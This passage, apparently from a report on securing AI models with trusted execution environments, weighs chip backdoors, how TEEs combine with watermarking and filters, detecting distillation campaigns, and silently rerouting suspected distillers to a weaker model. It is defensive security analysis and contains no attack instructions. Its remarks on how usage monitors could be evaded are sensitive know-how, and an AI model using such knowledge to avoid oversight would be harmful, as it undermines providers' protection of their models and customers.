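Most companies can reasonably accept this risk, because a chip maker caught helping to steal a customer's model would lose far more than the model was worth. The argument is weaker for a frontier model that a powerful government wants. For the most valuable models, RAND recommends that developers employ their own experts to look for unknown flaws in these components. These experts might find a backdoor, but one carefully hidden in a chip would be very hard to spot.

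### Do the other defences combine with a TEE?

Chrapek and colleagues say that TEEs don't interfere with other protections, because TEEs leave the model unchanged. This is true of anything the bank does before deployment, such as watermarking its model or removing private records from the training data. It is mostly true of filters and tool policies too, which can run inside the TEE but add code that has to be free of bugs.

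The bank can also easily monitor its clients' use, since its clients trust it and it controls the program. If a public chatbot promises to hide prompts from its own provider, that promise conflicts with monitoring. MeriTalk's *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models* reports that the agencies want AI companies to look for unusual prompts and share what they find with cloud platforms and other providers, which a provider can't do in the ordinary way without reading the prompts.

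A provider can spot some signs of distillation without reading prompts or responses. Help Net Security lists accounts that run day and night, new subscriptions that immediately hit their limits, and groups of accounts that act together. But *Caliber* (2026) assumes that a provider can't reliably tell distillation from heavy legitimate use, in which case relying on these signs will miss some copying and flag some honest customers.

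The provider could put a monitor inside the TEE and let out only a warning. But each question in a distillation campaign can look innocent. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) treats the evidence as building up over many requests. The monitor would therefore have to keep some information about users' past prompts, which a privacy-minded user may have chosen the service to avoid. A campaign spread over several companies would also be hard to detect unless they shared some of that information.

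The agencies also suggest that providers can move suspected distillers to a weaker model without telling them. This directly conflicts with attestation, which is supposed to let customers confirm that nobody has swapped the model. A provider could include both models and the switching rule in the attested program, but anyone who could read the rule could learn to avoid triggering it. If the provider kept the rule secret, honest customers could no longer be sure which model had answered them.
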